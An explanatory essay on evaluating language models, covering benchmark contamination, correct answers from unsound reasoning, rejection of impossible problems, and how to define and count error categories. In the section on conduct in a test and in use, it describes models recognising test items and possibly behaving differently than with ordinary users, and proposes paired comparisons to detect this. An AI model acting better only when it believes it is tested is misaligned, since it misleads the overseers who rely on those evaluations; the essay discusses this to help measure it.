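Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can change the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on MaxxBench's versions of the same tasks, which have slightly different requirements or starting code. The models scored 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower, respectively, on the MaxxBench versions.

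The models may have memorised solutions or adapted too closely to the original tasks, and either would explain the drop. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder. It would help to test a model trained before the original tasks were public. If its score fell as much, memorisation would not explain the drop. The sample is also small. If the two versions were unrelated sets of 89 tasks, the margin of error for each difference could be as much as 15 points, so the strength of the evidence depends on comparing results task by task.

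*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also has more direct evidence. Some base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A long word-for-word match is very hard to explain unless the model saw the passage in training. The match doesn't show how much this exposure raised the model's score, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway.

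Changing a question reveals memorised answers better than it reveals familiarity with the type of question. If a model has been trained on 10,000 arithmetic problems, another one with new names and numbers will still be of a familiar type. That familiarity is acceptable if the model is wanted for routine arithmetic, but a claim that it can reason about new kinds of problem needs to be tested with questions of a new kind.

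### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A model could get the correct answer to the nitrogen question, 0 J/K, by wrongly reasoning that constant temperature means constant entropy. Its answer would still match the reference. The mistake would show up on a question about the gas alone, where the same reasoning gives 0 instead of 2.88 J/K.

Guessing has a similar effect. If a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, it will get about 70 right, one in seven of them by luck.

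*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a red herring, meaning a detail that changed neither the economics nor the verified answer. The red herring lowered the models' accuracy and made them rate the problems as less difficult. Because the same models faced both versions, differences in difficulty between problems can't explain these results.

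Some correct answers to the plain versions must therefore have depended on the question containing nothing irrelevant. The reasoning behind them may still have been sound, since irrelevant details can mislead a capable student too. To find out how often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning, someone who knows the subject has to check each step in a random sample of them. Even this checks only the written reasoning, which may not be how the model reached its answer.

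A match also can't show whether a model will reject a problem that has no valid answer. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) mixed valid engineering problems with flawed ones, in which a given figure was physically impossible. As the title indicates, skill at calculating and skill at rejecting impossible problems did not go together. Comparing only the answers to valid problems would not reveal this, because those problems contain nothing to reject.

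### Conduct in a test and in use

Benchmark questions are often recognizable as test questions. They may have a standard format, invented company names or a tidy problem with all the necessary facts. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task appears to be a test, and they may then behave differently than they would with an ordinary user.

For factual questions this is probably a small problem, since a model that can name the largest city in Ohio is likely to do so in either setting. It is more serious for claims about behaviour, such as whether a model expresses uncertainty, gives way to a mistaken user or takes forbidden shortcuts. For these, a high match rate might show only that the model can recognise what the test rewards.

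Researchers can use paired comparison here too, by taking requests from real use, with the users' permission, and writing a second version of each that has the same content but looks like a test item. Readers then grade both answers without knowing which version each came from. If the model behaves well only on the test versions, the benchmark score will be too favourable. If it behaves the same on both, the test format probably isn't the cause of the good results. But the model may have recognised both versions as tests, so a check on a random sample of ordinary conversations is better evidence where privacy rules allow it.

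### Developing and counting error categories

People who read many wrong answers soon begin to see patterns, such as missing conditions, wrong units or facts about the wrong person. To turn these impressions into rates, readers need to separate the work of inventing the categories from the work of counting them:

1. **Draw wrong answers at random.** A sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of any error type that makes up 5% of the total.
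2. **Have two readers write notes separately.** Each describes what is wrong with every answer before seeing the other's notes. They then group the notes into categories together.
3. **Write down the definitions.** Each category needs a rule, a clear example and a borderline case. The readers also decide what to do when an answer has two errors, for example by recording both or only the one that comes first.
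4. **Test the definitions.** The readers label another batch separately, calculate kappa, and rewrite any definition that they applied differently.
5. **Fix the definitions and draw fresh answers.** The readers label these without changing the rules, and only these answers go into the published count.

The fresh answers matter because people can adjust a definition until it fits the cases in front of them. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports this problem in its own method. A program sorted replies that had accepted a flawed problem. It grouped them by what evidence of the flaw each reply showed, such as a statement that the design was infeasible or a calculated limit below the given figure. After the researchers corrected the program's rules, its labels matched the results of a check. But they had refined the search terms on those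 same replies, so they described the match as "neither held-out validation nor a human check".

For a more independent check, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol label 100 replies from models outside its own family. They drew 94 of these from the groups the program had created. Drawing from each group makes it easier to find faults in the definitions of rare categories, but it also makes those categories look more common than they are unless the researchers weight each group by its true size before reporting rates.

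Researchers can take their first set of categories from earlier work. Kamalloo and colleagues started with categories that Min and colleagues had developed on 50 EfficientQA questions, then divided them into finer ones for their own 493 answers. The broad categories came from other data, but the finer ones may fit these 493 answers better than they would fit new ones.

A count of errors should also be divided by the right total. In an invented example, model A answers 30% of questions incorrectly, and readers label 50 of a sample of 200 wrong answers as omissions. Omissions are therefore 25% of its errors, with a margin of error of 6 points, and about 7.5% of all its answers. Model B answers 10% of questions incorrectly, and half of its errors are omissions, which is 5% of all its answers. Omissions make up twice as large a share of model B's errors, but someone who uses model B will see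 fewer of them.
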